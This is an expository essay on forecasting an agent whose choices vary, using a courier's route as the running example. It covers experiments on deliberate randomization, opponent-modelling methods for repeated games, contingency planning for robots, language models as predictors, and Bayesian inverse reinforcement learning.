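Nearly all the variation was in four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva classed as hard. One offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery paying between 32 and 56. On each hard question, between 33 and 48 percent of students varied their answers when it was repeated in a row. Hardly anyone varied their answers when one option was clearly better, such as 85 tokens for certain against a one-in-four chance of 96 and otherwise 16 or less.

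In the first part, the students also saw each question once with a third option, to let a simulated coin choose the lottery for them. The coin cost one token, or 5 cents, and 29 percent of the students paid for it at least once. An agent who follows expected utility should never pay for the coin, because a mixture of two lotteries cannot be better than both.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomization was the main cause of the variation. They later asked students who had varied their answers to a question repeated in a row why they had done so. Two coders classified the explanations and agreed on 52 students. Of these, 41 said they had varied their answers on purpose, six said they had changed their minds, and one said they were indifferent. Most of those who varied on purpose mentioned hedging or diversifying. People can invent reasons after the fact, but the students' response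 times also fit this account. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median response time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 for each of the others. Two seconds is barely enough time to move the mouse, so the students were apparently not thinking the question through again.

The result also held in other settings. Thirteen of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers to a single lottery question with stakes ten times as high. Thirty-four percent of students choosing between earlier and later payments also varied their answers, as did 42 percent of students choosing how to divide money among three people.

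Agranov and Ortoleva's argument against the other explanations assumes that a random utility lasts for all three repetitions, and that a person does not gather new evidence about a question just answered. Without these assumptions, as they acknowledge, a model with errors or changing preferences can also produce different answers in a row. It seems reasonable to assume that moods last that long, but this is less obvious for noise in the brain, which could affect each answer separately.

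### Twenty choices on one screen

If deliberate randomization is a lasting habit, a predictor could look for it in the courier's other decisions. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested whether people who randomize in one kind of task also randomize in others. They showed 84 subjects twenty copies of each choice on one screen and paid them for one copy picked at random. There were four kinds of task. In one, subjects bet on a ball from a bingo cage, where the better bet had a larger chance of winning $25 rather than $5. In another, they chose between a risky bet and a certain $15. The other two were games, which a later section discusses.

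Agranov and colleagues counted a subject as mixing in a domain if, on at least one question, the subject chose each option fewer than 18 times. By this definition, 52 percent mixed in all four domains and 17 percent in none. Someone who varies in one kind of decision is therefore more likely to vary in another. This would give a predictor some reason to expect variation from a courier who also alternates between two lunch places.

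In the bingo cage question where the better bet won 80 percent of the time, the subjects who mixed still chose the worse bet about 4 or 5 times in 20. This lowered their chance of winning $25 to about 67 percent. Hedging cannot explain these choices, because the worse bet offers the same prizes with worse odds. The agent in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' theory never chooses such an option, so Agranov and colleagues reject that theory for these subjects, although they believe the subjects varied their choices deliberately.

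Subjects' choices at different odds also contradicted each other. In the 80 percent question, a subject could arrange any overall chance of winning between 20 and 80 percent, and in the 75 percent question, any chance between 25 and 75 percent. A subject who chooses a 60 percent chance in the wider range should choose it again in the narrower one, since it is still available. Subjects broke this rule in 82 percent of the comparisons where Agranov and colleagues could test it. No fixed preference over final outcomes fits this behaviour, and the only models that come close are those with a built-in preference for mixing.

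Three follow-up experiments tested other causes:

- Some people believe that a losing bet becomes "due" after a run of losses. To remove this reason for switching, the researchers told 84 new subjects that a single ball would settle all twenty bets. The subjects mixed about as often as before.
- Another 93 subjects made their choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. The share who mixed between a better and a worse bet was 41 percent, against 64 percent in the original experiment. The share who mixed between a risky bet and a certain payment hardly differed.
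- In an online version, the instructions asked subjects in bold red letters to make the same choice all twenty times. This had no detectable effect.

The second of these results suggests that there were two kinds of mixing. Some people sometimes chose a clearly worse bet because they did not think of each choice as possibly the only one that counted, and they stopped once the procedure made this plain. People kept mixing between a risky and a safe option, where neither is clearly better.

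Ordinary error does not explain these results well. When subjects faced the 80 percent question only once, 98 percent chose the better bet. If everyone made independent errors 2 percent of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 people would count as mixing over twenty choices. In the online experiment, probably between 19 and 38 percent mixed, even after the request not to. The comparison is imperfect because the single-choice subjects came from the sequential experiment and had already practised, but practice is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap suggests that asking for twenty choices at once produces variation that a single choice does not.

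### The case for strength of preference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes randomize when offered the chance, but they deny that this explains the inconsistency researchers usually observe, which appears when the same question is repeated after many others. Their paper, accepted by *Management Science* in November 2025, reanalyses Agranov and Ortoleva's data and adds three experiments.

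The reanalysis concerns the hard and easy questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation once they accounted for whether a question was hard. But the two lotteries differed in average payout by at most 7.25 tokens in each hard question and by at least 15 in each easy one. The labels "hard" and "easy" therefore already separated small differences from large ones, which left little for the utility measure to explain. This was likely because Agranov and Ortoleva had chosen hard questions that people in a pilot study answered slowly and split almost evenly on, as people do when two options are close in value.

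This criticism is persuasive, but it does not cover questions where one lottery is better in every respect. One such question offered 103 tokens or 98 tokens, both for certain. The difference is small, yet people almost never chose the smaller amount. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for the logit rule and similar models. They prefer models in which a person's attitude to risk varies, since more money is better under any attitude to risk.

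#### Matching the mixture to the record

Their first experiment included questions of intermediate difficulty. At the University of Zurich, 103 students answered 37 questions four times each, with the repetitions spread out. The researchers estimated each student's utilities from 20 other questions. The students varied their answers to 19 percent of the repeated questions, and did so more often when the estimated utilities of the options were closer.

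In the second part, the students saw the same 37 pairs and chose an urn that would give them the first lottery with probability 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. These are the only proportions that four choices can produce, so the researchers could compare the mixture each student wanted with their earlier choices. The students chose 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 in 945 cases. Their earlier choices had the same proportions in only 15.24 percent of those cases.

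Even a person who randomizes will sometimes fail this test, because random choices don't always match the intended proportions. Someone who wants a half-and-half mixture and tosses a fair coin for each of the four choices gets two of each only 37.5 percent of the time. If every student had chosen randomly each time with the urn's probabilities, about 41 percent of the records would have matched, but the actual figure is far lower. In 61 percent of the 945 cases, the student gave the same answer all four times, while independent randomization would have produced this in only about 25 percent.

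In the same data, however, students later asked for a mixture 51 percent of the time when they had varied their answers to a question, compared with 19 percent when they had not. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute this connection to a common cause, since people are both more willing to randomize and more prone to error when two options are close in value. This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out that some students were randomizing on purpose in both parts.

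#### Free and costly coins

The second experiment changed strength of preference directly. The 225 participants, recruited online, could choose either of two lotteries or a free coin toss. For half the questions, a "tax" cut all prizes by 50 percent, which made the lotteries closer in value. Participants chose the coin in 5.48 percent of taxed questions and 4.66 percent of untaxed ones, a small but statistically significant difference. In the taxed condition, they used the coin more often for the easy questions (8.66 percent) than for the hard ones (6.22 percent), which is the opposite of what one would expect from strength of preference.

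The third experiment varied the price of the coin. In it, 221 people answered the seven questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had repeated in a row. They saw each question four times without a coin and four times with one, at a price of nothing, 10, 30 or 50 pence. They used the free coin 11.89 percent of the time and the costly coins 4.48 percent of the time, and 165 of them never paid for a coin. By contrast, when no coin was offered, 32 percent of the sets of four answers to the same question included some variation.

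These figures are closer to those of the earlier experiment than they seem. If 165 people never paid, then 56 paid at least once, or 25 percent, close to the 29 percent that Agranov and Ortoleva found. The results look different because one paper emphasizes the number of people and the other the number of choices. The frequency per choice is more useful for prediction, and it is low.

The third experiment also gives limited support to either side. If deliberate randomization caused ordinary inconsistency, people who used the coin more should have varied more without it, but the correlation was close to zero. If strength of preference determined when people used the coin, they should have used it more when the lotteries were closer in value, but the data show no clear effect. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that these seven questions included no intermediate cases and that a coin offers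 only an even mixture, so the experiment was not well suited to testing either link.

### What each side still holds

Agranov and Ortoleva's strongest evidence is still that people varied their answers when asked the same question several times in a row. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this convincing evidence that people like to randomize when the option is explicit and obvious, but they have two reservations. Announcing three identical questions may suggest to people that they are supposed to vary their answers, and new random noise in each answer could also produce the variation. The later online experiment weakens the first objection because it asked people to be consistent, though it used a different task. The second objection remains open because nobody has shown directly whether the noise changes each time the same question is repeated.

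Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also dispute that people have a stable tendency to randomize. They argue that people with noisier judgement would vary more in every domain, and so would people who happen to be close to indifference in all of them. Either noise or near-indifference could explain why 52 percent always mixed. These explanations do not account well for the bets on the bingo cage, where people rarely chose the worse bet when they faced the question only once.

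When repetitions of a choice are far apart, strength of preference is the better-supported explanation. In the questionnaire after the third experiment, about 90 percent of participants said they had noticed the repetitions, and 84 percent of those said they had tried to be consistent. Only ten people clearly described hedging. Deliberate randomization becomes much more likely when an agent faces several copies of a choice together.

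The courier's situation lies between these two. Her choices are a day apart, but she knows she will face the same one tomorrow. She also lives with the result of every choice, while subjects in these experiments were paid for only one. If she enjoys the view from the bridge but tires of the traffic, alternating may give her a better week than either route alone. Researchers deliberately removed this reason for varying, so their results probably understate how often people vary on purpose in daily life.

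### Telling the explanations apart for one courier

A predictor would need to watch the courier on about 100 mornings when the bridge is slightly slower to distinguish reliably between a bridge probability of 0.60 and one of 0.48. A delay worth 3 instead of 0.5 would separate the explanations much faster. The bridge probability would then be 0.07 under the logit rule, 0.40 under a constant tremble if the delay reverses her preference, and still 0.60 under daily preferences stronger than 3. If she took the bridge at most once in ten mornings with the longer delay, the predictor could largely dismiss the tremble and the strong daily preferences. The chance of so few bridge trips is 85 percent under the logit rule, 5 percent with the tremble and 0.2 percent with strong daily preferences.

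This would not show whether she varies on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a test that uses a third option. Any random utility model satisfies *regularity*, which means that removing one option cannot make another less likely to be chosen. For example, whenever the bridge is the best of three routes, it is still the best after one of the others is removed. They prove that an agent who truly randomizes in the way their theory describes must violate regularity for some set of options.

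For example, suppose the courier who balances speed against calm can also take a ferry that scores 3.9 on both. She ignores it, because mixing the bridge and tunnel gives her an average of 4 on both. If the tunnel closes, she can no longer use it to balance the bridge, and her best policy is to take the ferry about nine mornings in ten. Removing the tunnel therefore lowers the probability that she takes the bridge from 0.60 to about 0.10. Such a fall would rule out random utility, but it would not prove that she randomizes on purpose, because people also violate regularity for other reasons. The absence of a fall would not rule out deliberate randomization either, because the model of Fudenberg and colleagues satisfies regularity.

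The predictor can learn the most by asking the courier to name a route three times within a few minutes at the junction, with a random draw deciding which answer she has to follow. If her preference lasts all morning, she will name the same route each time. If each answer independently has a 0.6 probability of being the bridge, her answers will differ on 72 percent of mornings, whether the cause is error or a wish to vary.

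The predictor can then point out the difference and let her change her answers. If she made a mistake, she will want to correct it. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck that used this method with lotteries. People who had answered the same question differently usually changed their answers to match, though some may have done so only because the experimenter had drawn attention to the inconsistency. A courier who keeps her mixed answers even then is probably varying on purpose.

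## Modelling each branch separately

Whatever makes the courier vary her route, she crosses the river in one of two places. Suppose the bridge is 2 km north of the junction and the tunnel 2 km south of it, and the predictor has to name the point where she will cross. With north as positive and a 0.6 probability of the bridge, the average crossing point is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4 km

Forecasting a crossing 0.4 km north of the junction gives the smallest expected squared error, 3.84, against 6.4 for naming the bridge. But the courier never crosses there, because there is only open water. Minimizing expected squared error always leads to the average, even when the average is impossible. Minimizing expected distance favours the bridge instead, with an expected miss of 1.6 km, compared with 1.92 km for the average. The bridge is a real crossing, but naming it alone leaves out the possibility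 that the courier takes the tunnel.

A margin of error around the average doesn't help much. A bell curve with the correct average and spread puts only about 24 percent of its probability within half a kilometre of either crossing, although she is certain to cross there. Robots that move among people face the same difficulty. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) consider a car approaching a pedestrian who may keep walking or turn back. They warn that some faster planning methods are unsuitable when the possibilities are this separate, because those methods approximate the robot's beliefs with bell curves.

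The remedy is to give each branch its own probability and its own model of what follows. Suppose the courier buys fuel on 30 percent of bridge mornings and 90 percent of tunnel mornings, or 54 percent of mornings overall. A predictor who picks the likelier route and, separately, the likelier answer about fuel will forecast the bridge with a stop, which happens on only 18 percent of mornings. The most common outcome is the bridge without a stop, at 42 percent. Separate models also let the predictor infer the route from the fuel purchase. If the courier bought fuel today, the probability that she took the bridge falls from 60 percent to about 33 percent.

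### Three habits with the same split

The 0.6 can come from different habits. Suppose a new courier joins a depot where 60 percent of all trips use the bridge, and the predictor knows nothing else about her. She may choose afresh each morning, with a 0.6 probability of taking the bridge. She may have a fixed route, if 60 percent of the depot's couriers always take the bridge and the rest always take the tunnel. Or she may keep to one route for a while and then switch, with a 0.10 chance of moving from bridge to tunnel on any morning and a 0.15 chance of moving back. A courier who switches this way also takes the bridge 60 percent of the time in the long run, because switches in the two directions then balance (0.6 × 0.10 = 0.4 × 0.15).

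| Habit | Two bridges in a row | Bridge after a bridge morning | Bridge after a tunnel morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent daily choice | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fixed route | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Switching | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

A predictor who knows only the 60 percent figure makes the same forecast for her first morning under all three. The difference between the three is already large for any plan that covers two mornings.

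With the switching habit, the latest choice matters less the further ahead the predictor looks. After a bridge morning, the probability that the agent takes the bridge is 0.90 the next day, about 0.83 the day after, and 0.62 on the tenth day, almost the long-run figure.

### Weighing the candidate rules

A predictor who doesn't know which habit the courier has can treat each possible habit as a *type*, a complete rule of behaviour with a probability attached. Game theorists introduced methods of this kind in the 1960s, and AI researchers later adopted them for programs that have to work with unfamiliar partners. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys these methods. The procedure has four steps.

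1. List the candidate rules. Here they are independent choice, switching, "always the bridge" and "always the tunnel".
2. Give each a prior probability. The predictor might give one third to independent choice and one third to switching, and divide the remaining third between the two fixed rules in the ratio 60 to 40.
3. After each morning, multiply the probability of each rule by the probability that the rule gave to the route she took. Then divide all the results by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. If she takes the bridge on her first morning, "always the tunnel" drops out and the other three rules have one third each.
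4. Forecast with the weighted average of the rules' own forecasts. For the second morning, this gives (0.6 + 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.83 for the bridge.

Averaging is harmless in the last step because it combines probabilities rather than locations, so the result is still a forecast about the bridge and the tunnel.

If the agent takes the bridge again on the second morning, the weights become 0.24 for independent choice, 0.40 for the fixed route and 0.36 for switching. Taking the tunnel instead is more informative, because it rules out the fixed route and leaves independent choice four times as likely as switching.

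Telling independent choice from switching takes little time. Each repeated bridge multiplies the odds in favour of switching by 1.5, each repeated tunnel multiplies them by about 2.1, and each change of route divides them by four. If the courier has the switching habit, about ten further mornings typically bring the odds to 20 to 1. If she chooses independently, about eight typically bring them to 20 to 1 the other way. Telling a fixed route from switching takes much longer, because the two look the same until she switches. Ten bridges in a row favour the fixed route by only 2.6 to 1, and it takes 30 in a row to reach 20 to 1.

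The original courier has used both routes, so she has no fixed route. If her six bridge mornings all came before her four tunnel mornings, her record favours switching over independent choice by 18 to 1. If the order was three bridges, two tunnels, three bridges and two tunnels, her record favours independent choice by 2.8 to 1. These odds assume that the switching rates are known. A predictor who had to estimate them from the same ten mornings would have weaker evidence.

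### When the true rule is not on the list

Suppose the courier alternates strictly between bridge and tunnel, and the predictor has listed only independent choice and switching. After ten mornings, the odds are 262,144 to 1 in favour of independent choice. The predictor is practically certain of a false rule, and gives the bridge a probability of 0.6 on a morning when she is sure to take it. Bayes' rule compares the listed rules only with one another so, as Albrecht and Stone point out, the predictor cannot tell from the resulting beliefs that the list is wrong.

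Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game will eventually forecast each other almost perfectly, provided that their beliefs give some probability to every event that has any chance of happening. This condition is demanding. A forecaster who treats the alternating courier's choices as independent gives some probability to any sequence of ten mornings, but none to the courier alternating forever.

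The predictor therefore needs a way to detect behaviour that no rule on its list explains. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) describes BPR+, a method for playing repeated games that includes such a check. BPR+ tracks the average probability of recent results under each known rule, and starts to learn a new rule if that average stays below a threshold for all of them.

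A check of this form would miss the alternating courier, though, because it doesn't measure whether each choice depends on the last. A model of independent choice gives her actual routes an average probability of 0.50, and a courier who did choose independently would score only 0.52. Counting runs would reveal the pattern, since only 2 of the 252 possible orders of five bridges and five tunnels alternate perfectly.

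Another protection is to put a flexible rule on the list. Albrecht and Stone point out that a type can itself be a learning method. For example, one type could apply the rule of succession separately to mornings after a bridge and mornings after a tunnel. If the predictor had given this type a prior of 5 percent and independent choice a prior of 95 percent, this type would have become slightly more probable than independent choice by the tenth morning and reached a probability of about 77 percent by the twelfth.

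*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) compares the two approaches in simple simulated games, including a version of soccer. The opponent switched to an unlisted strategy at the 200th episode. A method limited to its list of known strategies did not respond well, while methods that could learn a new model recovered. But the list doesn't have to be perfect, since Albrecht and Stone cite a program that played a pursuit game well without the true types on its list, as long as it had sufficiently similar ones.

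### Hidden modes

The switching model treats every change of route as a change of habit. But a courier who has settled on the tunnel may still take the bridge once, perhaps because of an accident on the tunnel road. A *hidden-mode model* separates the habit from the choice. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a model as having a few modes, each with a fixed pattern of behaviour. Only one mode is active at a time, and the observer has to infer which one from past observations.

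Suppose the courier takes the bridge 90 percent of the time in her bridge mode and 10 percent of the time in her tunnel mode, and has a 10 percent chance of changing mode between one morning and the next. The predictor starts with even odds on the two modes. After six bridges followed by four tunnels, the predicted probability that she takes the bridge the next morning is 0.19.

If she then takes the bridge on the eleventh morning, either she has changed mode or this is an exception. The forecast probability that she takes the bridge on the twelfth morning is 0.52. This is between the 0.75 expected if she tends to repeat herself and the 0.29 expected if her habit changed lastingly after the sixth morning. Her choice on the twelfth morning largely settles which explanation is right, and the forecast for the thirteenth is 0.76 if she takes the bridge again and 0.25 if she goes back to the tunnel.

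Forecasts like these need only a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing the best response to an opponent with hidden modes is much harder, because each move affects both the payoff and what the player learns. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues add that these models need a separate learning phase before play and cannot pick up a new mode during it.

### An opponent with two rules

Researchers on *opponent modelling* study the courier's problem in games, where the predictor is also a player. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ways of handling a changing opponent into five groups: ignoring the changes, forgetting old data, preparing responses to particular kinds of opponent, learning a model of the opponent, and reasoning about what the opponent believes.

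A standard test is the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues use, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The *Tit-for-Tat* strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The *Pavlov* strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

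Suppose an opponent plays Tit-for-Tat for 50 rounds, then Pavlov for 50, and so on. Its next move depends on the last round and on the rule in force:

| Last round | Tit-for-Tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the predictor defected | Defect | Defect |
| Only the opponent defected | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate |

The simplest way to model this opponent is to count its moves. In *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the probabilities of its next move. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) points out that such models assume a player chooses independently in every round, with fixed probabilities, and this opponent meets neither assumption.

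Counting separately for each kind of last round is better because it predicts the top two rows of the table perfectly. In the bottom two rows, the record is evenly split if each situation arises equally often under both rules, so the forecast is 0.5, even though no move was random. One observation in either of these rows identifies the current rule, which determines the move in both, but separate counts do not use this connection.

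Going further back in the history would help, but it would require more counts. A round has four possible outcomes, so a record of the last three rounds needs 64 separate counts. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that limit this number by dropping any set of past events that does not lead to confident forecasts.

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) applies fictitious play to language models. Its prompt contains a written average of the opponent's past policies, and the model must produce a policy that wins as often as possible against that average. For the opponent in this example, the average would be a player who tosses a coin after its own defections. The opponent never played that way, so this is the same averaging error, made with policies instead of places.

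A single fixed rule can also produce a mixed record. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) notes that one such strategy alternates between cooperation and defection when its opponent always defects. A predictor who looked only at the opponent's last move would see the strategy cooperate half the time and defect half the time in response to the same move.

### Noticing the switch

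If the predictor always cooperates, the opponent in the example cooperates under both rules, so the predictor can't tell when it switches between them. To find out which rule is in force, the predictor can defect twice and then cooperate. In the third round, Tit-for-Tat defects and Pavlov cooperates. The predictor scores 4 points fewer against Tit-for-Tat and 1 fewer against Pavlov than it would by cooperating throughout. Steady cooperation is the best long-run reply to both rules, so a player who only wants points should skip the test, but predicting what would follow an accidental defection requires knowing which rule is in force.

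A player can also lose points by missing a switch. Another strategy, Bully, always defects, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 point per round. If the opponent then changes to Tit-for-Tat, it copies the player's defections, so it still appears to be playing Bully. The player keeps earning 1 point per round when 3 are available. Cooperating once gives up 1 point but reveals the change in the next round.

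Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend *drift exploration*, continuing to test the opponent even after finding a good reply. They also warn that a careless test can provoke the opponent into switching to something worse. A predictor who only watches the courier cannot test her and has to wait for a morning when the candidate rules give different forecasts.

Methods for detecting a switch differ mainly in what they monitor and what they keep. MDP-CL, an earlier method from the same group, builds a second model from recent rounds and compares it with the current one. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it discards both and starts again with random moves. DriftER instead monitors the model's error rate and treats a sustained rise as a sign that the opponent has changed. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues,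 2017) tested DriftER in the prisoner's dilemma and a simulated energy market.

BPR+ keeps its old models, so when the opponent returns to Tit-for-Tat after 50 rounds of Pavlov, BPR+ can reuse its model of Tit-for-Tat, while MDP-CL has to learn it again. To be able to switch back, BPR+ never lets the probability of a known rule fall to zero, because no evidence could then raise it. Suppose the probability of Pavlov has dropped to a floor of 1 percent and the opponent departs from its current rule by accident 5 percent of the time. One move that fits only Pavlov raises the probability to 16 percent, and a second raises it to 78 percent.

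BPR+ recognizes opponents by the rewards it receives. Rizvee (2024) argues that this works poorly where rewards are irregular, and that a method should use actions alone to detect switches. The courier's predictor has to do this because it receives no reward for watching her.

All these methods need the opponent to keep following a rule for a while. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), detection became less accurate when the opponent switched rules quickly, because the opponent could switch again before the learning program had adjusted. If a predictor needs five rounds to recognize each switch, it uses the right model 90 percent of the time against an opponent that switches every 50 rounds, but only half the time against one that switches every 10. At that speed, a single model of the whole cycle may work better than a separate model for each rule.

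### Language models as predictors

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested whether language models can predict an opponent's actions from its past moves. The models played a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two actions, in which the seeker wins if both players choose the same action and the hider wins otherwise. The opponents were programs with known rules, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the opponent's true choice probability.

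The researchers scored forecasts and winnings separately. In this game, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same move, so a player can do well with poor forecasts. For example, training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to choose good moves improved its results against the opponent it had trained on, but on six recorded games its forecasts were still less accurate than a constant answer of 0.5.

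Xie and colleagues then trained the same model directly on the opponents' choice probabilities. It forecast well when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. Without that description, its average squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error by about a third, compared with the same amount of training on full descriptions. The forecasts improved for the more sophisticated opponents but worsened for the simplest one.

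GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, also had trouble inferring the opponent's state. Its estimates of what the opponent expected it to do were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. When Xie and colleagues supplied the correct expectation, the share of decisions on which GPT-5.4 chose the better action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. This comparison covers only 54 decisions from six games, and a very simple rule could also have turned the supplied number into a good move. Still, it suggests that GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about the opponent than at extracting it from the record.

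The opponents in these tests adapted to the other player, but each kept the same rule throughout. The tests therefore didn't measure how well a language model would track an opponent that alternates between Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, where the model would also have to notice each switch.

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, a Mixtral model tended to keep defecting when its opponent had started by defecting. A predictor who recorded only the last round would miss this effect.

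### Planning before the branches part

People who depend on the courier's route often have to act before they know it. Suppose a colleague on the far bank has to hand her a parcel as she leaves the crossing. The colleague will learn which way she came only when she appears, and she will wait five minutes. Each kilometre takes the colleague two minutes to drive. If the colleague waits at the bridge, the handover fails on the 40 percent of mornings when the courier takes the tunnel, because the tunnel exit is eight minutes away. From the midpoint, either exit is four minutes away, so the handover always succeeds. The spot 0.4 km north of the midpoint, though useless as a forecast of her crossing point, is also a good place to wait, since the longer drive from there takes 4.8 minutes.

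In *contingency planning*, a plan begins with steps that suit every branch and then continues separately for each. The planner Cassandra, described in *Planning for Contingencies*, made a copy of its goal for every possible outcome of an uncertain event and planned for each copy separately. No step in the plan for one outcome could rely on a different outcome.

Peters and colleagues extend the idea to situations where the other agent reacts to the plan. Their robot calculates one path for each intention the pedestrian may have, and minimizes the average cost of these paths, weighted by the probability of each intention. All the paths must begin with the same actions until the *branching time*, when the robot expects to know what the pedestrian intends.

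The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the branching time. If branching is immediate, the robot has to pick one path and ignore the other. When the two intentions are equally likely, this puts it on a collision course half the time. If the paths never separate, the robot brakes hard because it has to treat both sides of the road as blocked. With a branching time in between, it can move forward slowly and prepare to pass on either side.

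Waiting helps only if the information arrives early enough to act on. If the courier would wait only three minutes, a colleague at the midpoint would miss her every morning, whereas going to the bridge in advance would succeed on 60 percent of mornings.

Several uncertainties may also resolve at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each uncertainty its own branching time. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1 for two equally likely options, 0.97 for a 60/40 split, 0.29 for a 95/5 split and 0 for certainty. For each possible intention, the method simulates what the robot would observe and finds when the entropy would first fall below a chosen threshold. The branching time is the latest of these moments, so the robot does not commit until every possible intention would be clear.

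In 100 simulated encounters with two people who revealed their intentions at different times, the robot passed both safely in 94 cases with separate branching times and in 66 with a single one. In four cases, it succeeded only with the single branching time. Each planning step took an average of 0.46 seconds to compute but covered only 0.2 seconds of simulated time, so the method was still too slow to control a real robot on that computer.

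### How many branches to keep

The number of combinations grows quickly. Four other vehicles with two possible intentions each give 16 scenarios. Lechardoy and colleagues handled that many in an overtaking example, at about two seconds per step. If the courier faced ten junctions with two options at each, she would have 1,024 possible routes, and a record of ten mornings could cover at most ten of them.

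Every split also leaves less data for each branch. Suppose the predictor wants to forecast how long the courier takes to reach her first customer once the route is known. Using the average of all ten mornings ignores any difference between the routes, while separate averages rest on only six mornings and four. If the times vary equally on both routes, with standard deviation σ, separate averages have the smaller expected squared error when the true difference between the routes is greater than

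σ × √(1/6 + 1/4) ≈ 0.65σ

If her times typically vary by ten minutes, the split is worthwhile when the routes' true average times differ by more than about six and a half minutes. The predictor doesn't know the true difference, and a gap in ten mornings of data may be partly luck. A sensible compromise is to move each branch's average part of the way towards the overall average, moving it less as data accumulate. The predictor can check on held-out mornings whether the split improves the forecasts.

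The crossing point needs no such calculation, because the two crossings are 4 km apart and neither moves. A planner can merge branches without loss if they lead to the same forecast and call for the same response. Dropping a rare branch saves effort and barely changes the average forecast, but a planner should keep it if being unprepared for it would be disastrous, as it would be for a driver who ruled out a pedestrian turning back.

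## Using the agent's preferences to weigh the branches

So far, the probability of each branch has come from the courier's past choices, but her record contains no mornings when the toll had doubled or a ferry was running. To forecast her choice on such a morning, a predictor needs to know what she wants, such as how much she would pay to arrive ten minutes sooner. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the part of machine learning that tries to infer such preferences from behaviour.

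### From behaviour back to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in whatever way earns it the most reward. Researchers describe the task with a few ingredients, which fit a courier equally well:

- The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, such as "at the junction with a nearly empty tank".
- The *actions* are what the agent can do in each state, such as taking the bridge.
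- The *transition probabilities* are the chances that an action leads from one state to another. The tunnel might lead to a traffic jam one time in five.
- The *reward function* gives a number for how much the agent values each action in each state.
- The *discount rate*, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value.

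The value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. A courier who dislikes the tunnel may therefore still take it to reach a filling station on the far side.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for reward functions that would explain the observed states and actions. If the filling station moves to the bridge side, a predictor who knows that the courier wants fuel will expect her to take the bridge when her tank is low, while one who knows only that she has taken the tunnel at such times will wrongly predict the tunnel.

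Ng and Russell formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Under that assumption, a courier who uses both routes in one condition must value them exactly equally. The assumption is also not enough to identify the rewards, because all behaviour is optimal if every reward is zero.

### A probability for each reward function

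Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computes a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. The calculation is the same as for types, with reward functions as the hypotheses. In the usual version, the agent follows the logit rule at every step, so it can make contradictory choices under any reward function but is unlikely to when one action is much better than the other.

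Only the *value gap* matters for the courier's choice at the junction, meaning how much more she values the bridge than the tunnel. Suppose the noise parameter is 1 and the predictor initially considers gaps of 0, 0.4 and 2 equally likely. The last column of the table covers the case where roadworks then lower the value of the bridge by 0.5.

| Value gap | Probability of the bridge | Chance of her exact record | Probability of this gap after ten mornings | Bridge after the roadworks |
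|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00098 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.00119 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.00009 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

Weighting the forecasts by the probabilities of the gaps gives 0.57 for the bridge on the eleventh morning, and 0.45 if the roadworks have started. Counting gives almost the same first figure, 0.58, but could not supply a forecast that accounts for the roadworks.

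The split record is good evidence that the courier is nearly indifferent. With a gap of 2, she would have taken the bridge on almost nine mornings in ten, so the record lowers that gap's probability from one third to 4 percent. But the forecast depends on which gaps the predictor considers, and these three leave out any preference for the tunnel. If the predictor adds gaps of −0.4 and −2 and gives all five equal weight, the forecast drops to 0.54.

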